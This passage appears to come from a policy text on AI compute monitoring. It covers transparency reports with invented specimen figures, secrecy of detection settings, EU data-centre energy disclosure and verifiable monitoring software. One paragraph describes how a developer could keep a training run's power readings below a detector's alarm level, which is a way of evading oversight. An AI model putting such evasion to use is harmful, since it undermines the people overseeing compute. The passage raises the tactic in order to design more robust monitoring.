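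A report can identify customers without naming them. If it gives 12 flags in total and 9 for AI companies, readers can work out that the other customers had 3, even if the report leaves that number blank. To prevent this, the monitor can merge small groups or publish their figures for several years together. Floor plans, guard routines and network layouts should stay secret because they could help a thief or saboteur. Hiding a large site's address achieves less, since the building is visible in satellite images.

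### A specimen annual report

All the figures below are invented. They describe one year of the hypothetical monitor from earlier sections, which flagged 518 of 10,000 large workloads.

| Customer type | Workloads monitored | Flags (customers affected) | Confirmed violations | Cleared | Unresolved | Lawful workloads wrongly flagged | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 6,000 | 240 (90) | 11 | 215 | 14 | 3.6–3.8% | 5 of 9 |
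| Universities | 500 | 110 (8) | 0 | 103 | 7 | 21–22% | 9 of 9 |
| Other businesses | 3,500 | 168 (75) | 6 | 152 | 10 | 4.4–4.6% | 4 of 7 |
| Total | 10,000 | 518 (173) | 17 | 470 | 31 | 4.7–5.0% | 18 of 25 |

The confirmed violations are those that stood after any appeal. The percentages are ranges because 31 cases remain open. The lower figure assumes that all 31 were violations, and the higher figure assumes that all were lawful. Both figures also assume that the unflagged workloads were lawful. The auditor has to test that assumption, but a few missed violations would hardly change the result.

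Each column makes a particular misleading claim harder to sustain.

| Column | Claim it prevents |
|---|---|
| Workloads monitored | "We flagged only 518 workloads", which could mean 518 out of 600 |
| Flags (customers affected) | "Any one customer is rarely flagged", when eight universities received 110 flags |
| Confirmed violations | "We caught 518 suspicious workloads", when 17 are known to have broken a rule |
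| Cleared | "Only rule breakers come under suspicion", when 470 flagged workloads were lawful |
| Unresolved | "Only 470 flags were wrong", when the number could be as high as 501 |
| Lawful workloads wrongly flagged | "The error rate is 5 percent", when it is over 20 percent for universities |
| Appeals won | "There were only 25 appeals, so customers accept our decisions", when 18 of them succeeded |

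The report also needs a figure for missed violations. Suppose the auditor secretly planted 200 test violations and the monitor missed 10. The best estimate of the miss rate is 5 percent, but with so few tests, the true rate for violations of that kind could plausibly be from about 2.5 to 9 percent.

A statement that the inspector found no misuse means little without the number of staff look-ups the inspector checked. If the inspector checked ten, chosen at random, and all were proper, the misuse rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The report should also give the number of times the monitor shared data with another agency, and list anything nobody counted, such as tenants that data centers turned away. Publishing unfavorable figures may reduce trust in the monitor somewhat, as the experiments on transparency suggest, but outsiders can't check the monitor's claims without the figures.

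### Does openness help evaders?

The usual argument for secrecy is that publishing monitoring methods helps people evade them, which is partly right. A developer who knew the exact alarm level of a power-based detector could add irregular pauses to a training run until the readings stayed just below that level.

Customers have to know a rule to follow it, so the monitor should publish the compute threshold, what customers must declare and by when, and what evidence will clear a flag. It can keep detection settings confidential, such as the confidence score at which a classifier raises an alarm, since these affect only who comes under scrutiny. Some settings also act as rules, though. If the monitor demands ownership papers from everyone above 500,000 chip-hours, lawful customers need to know that number so they can prepare. Kimpson's detector flagged routine prompt reading when nobody had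 declared it, so customers of a similar monitor would need to know that they must declare it.

The US tax system is a precedent for publishing rules while keeping detection methods secret. Tax law is public, and the IRS publishes how often it audits people at different income levels, but it keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. Such secrecy can deter cheating, but it can also hide unfairness. In 2023, Elzayn and colleagues reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not collect data on race. They needed confidential tax records to find this. An auditor of a compute monitor would need similar access to the monitor's settings and to the cases those settings select.

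Even where secrecy is justified, security engineers advise against relying on it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine, as long as the key remains secret. A leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key. Detection settings can leak when an employee leaves for another company. Customers can also discover them by running harmless test jobs and noting which ones prompt questions.

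A classifier has no key, so the principle does not apply exactly. The nearest substitute is random inspection. If the monitor announces that it will closely inspect a random 20 percent of large jobs each month, a forbidden run that lasts six months has about a 74 percent chance of being inspected at least once (1 − 0.8^6). Reading the announcement does not help the violator avoid inspection. At 5 percent a month, the chance falls to 26 percent.

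A sensible policy is to keep the monitor's current settings confidential but have the auditor recruit people who know them to try to hide a training run. If they can do it easily, a well-funded developer probably can too, and secrecy is mainly protecting the monitor's reputation.

### Reports on government data requests

Technology companies have long published how often governments ask for their users' data. Google began in 2010, and Microsoft, Amazon and others followed. The reports usually give the number of requests and how often the company handed over data, without naming anyone.

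Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, a company that has received national security demands may publish only a range for the number it received. The narrowest ranges are 100 wide, and a company that uses them must combine all types of demand into one total and wait a year. A reader who sees "0–99" cannot tell whether the company received 1 demand or 99. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers, but an appeals court ruled against it in 2023 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

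In ordinary criminal cases, a court can forbid a company from telling a customer that the government has demanded their data. Microsoft said in 2016 that it had received nearly 2,600 such orders in 18 months, and that about two-thirds had no end date. The Justice Department then told its prosecutors to limit most new orders to a year.

Ranges would be especially unhelpful for compute monitoring because the numbers are small. The law also allows ranges 250 wide, and the specimen report's 17 confirmed violations would then appear as "0–249". A monitor that had caught nobody would look the same as one that had caught 200. A monitoring law should therefore let providers publish exact counts of the monitor's demands. Outsiders could also use these counts to check the monitor's reports. If the monitor reported 60 demands for detailed power readings and the providers' reports added up to 90, someone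 would have to explain the difference.

### Europe's confidential energy figures

Throughout 2026, the EU has debated whether to make public the energy reports it collects from individual data centers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to send these reports to a European database every year. Its public annexes list the required data and explain how to measure them. But Article 5 makes each site's figures confidential and allows only national and EU totals to be published.

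*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces this clause to the industry. A draft from December 2023 said that the data should be published "in aggregated form". Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then each proposed the same wording, which also ruled out access through freedom of information requests. The Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. This is compatible with their account, since the draft called for aggregation but did not ban access.

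Operators have a legitimate concern that a rival could use a site's electricity use to estimate roughly how many AI chips it holds and follow its growth from year to year. The energy efficiency directive behind the regulation therefore exempts information protected by trade secret law. The regulation goes further by treating every figure for every site as commercially sensitive, including floor area. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that this could break EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection.

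The Commission fears that operators would stop reporting if the figures became public, according to people familiar with its thinking. Yet even with a promise of secrecy, only around 770 data centers, 36 percent of those eligible, had reported. The share might have been lower without the promise, but reporting is compulsory and governments can penalize operators who don't comply.

Pressure on the Commission grew during the year. Joyner and Schmidt's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May to drop the clause. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes requests for the data in all 27 member states and a complaint to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention. According to The News International's *Are Europe's data centres hiding their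 water use?* (2026), that investigation found that 44 of 186 large data centers in the Netherlands, one of the more open countries, had published their electricity use.

On September 21, 2026, the Commission proposed a public label for each site. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) says the label would grade energy and water efficiency from A to G and show where the site's power comes from. The first labels are due from August 15, 2027, and operators will not be able to challenge a rating once it is issued. Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, could still block the plan but not amend it. They were examining it in November, when a member of Parliament's industry committee called for consumption figures for each site, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*.

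The label would not show how much electricity a site uses. Its energy grade depends on the site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Mondaq's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) gives the limits as 1.15 or less for an A and more than 1.9 for a G. A site that used 1,150 gigawatt-hours a year to deliver 1,000 to its computers would get an A, while one that used 20 to deliver 10 would get a G. The first would use more than 50 times as much electricity. Compute monitors could mislead in the same way by publishing a grade for accuracy without the number of customers they flagged.

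Site-level figures circulate despite secrecy. In December, *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) presented estimates for about 2,900 active and planned sites, based on sources such as planning documents, commercial data and satellite images. The Commission declined to comment because it did not know the methods, although it holds reported figures that could correct some of the estimates.

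The legal argument may not apply to compute monitoring, because a customer's chip-hours are probably not environmental information. But the drafting lesson still applies, so a monitoring law should list the items that stay secret, give the reason for each, and make the rest public.

### Checking the monitoring software

A monitor can publish a list of the data it collects, but outsiders also need to know whether its software follows the list. Four methods, used together, let them check:

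1. **Published source code** lets programmers read what the software collects and where it sends the data.
2. **A reproducible build** shows that the program customers run comes from that code. Normally, two people who build a program from the same code get slightly different files, because details such as the date end up inside. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can build the program and check that its hash matches the official one.
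3. **A public log** records the hash of every version. Like a tamper-evident access log, it links its entries so that outsiders can detect changes. In a log of a million versions, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular version is included. This makes it hard to give one customer a special version unnoticed.
4. **Attestation** shows that a machine is running a version in the log.

Apple has used most of this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production version and to list the versions in a tamper-proof log. The phone sends a request only if the server's attestation shows that it runs listed software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds two requirements that would suit a compute monitor. Apple's staff must have no special access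 that bypasses the privacy protections, even during an outage, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user's data.

Apple also invited outsiders to look for flaws. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* describes a virtual research lab for inspecting the software, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* sets out rewards for reporting weaknesses. But Apple has published source code for only some components, so researchers have to study much of the system as compiled code, which is harder to read. Users also have to trust Apple as the maker of the chips.

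### What the agent's code leaves unproved

The Fleet Intelligence agent, whose source code is public, sends its data to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts, as Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains. Nvidia calls the platform fully auditable, but the agent's code shows only what leaves the customer's machine. It cannot show:

- how long Nvidia keeps the data, or who looks at it;
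- whether Nvidia combines it with sales records or passes it to a government;
- how the server estimates a chip's location, or how often it is wrong.

Connections to the server may also reveal information that the agent never reports. Any internet connection reveals the sender's network address and the time of the message, and if thousands of chips suddenly stop sending messages, that may show that a site has shut down.

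Nvidia could publish and attest its server software as Apple does, but this would give customers less assurance. Apple designed its servers to delete a user's data after answering the request. A location monitor needs to keep some history to notice that a chip has moved, and attestation cannot rule out that someone copied the records after they left the attested program. Nvidia could limit what can be copied by having that program release only each chip's country and the date of its last report. Customers would still depend on a contract or law that limits how Nvidia uses those records, and on an auditor who can inspect Nvidia's systems.
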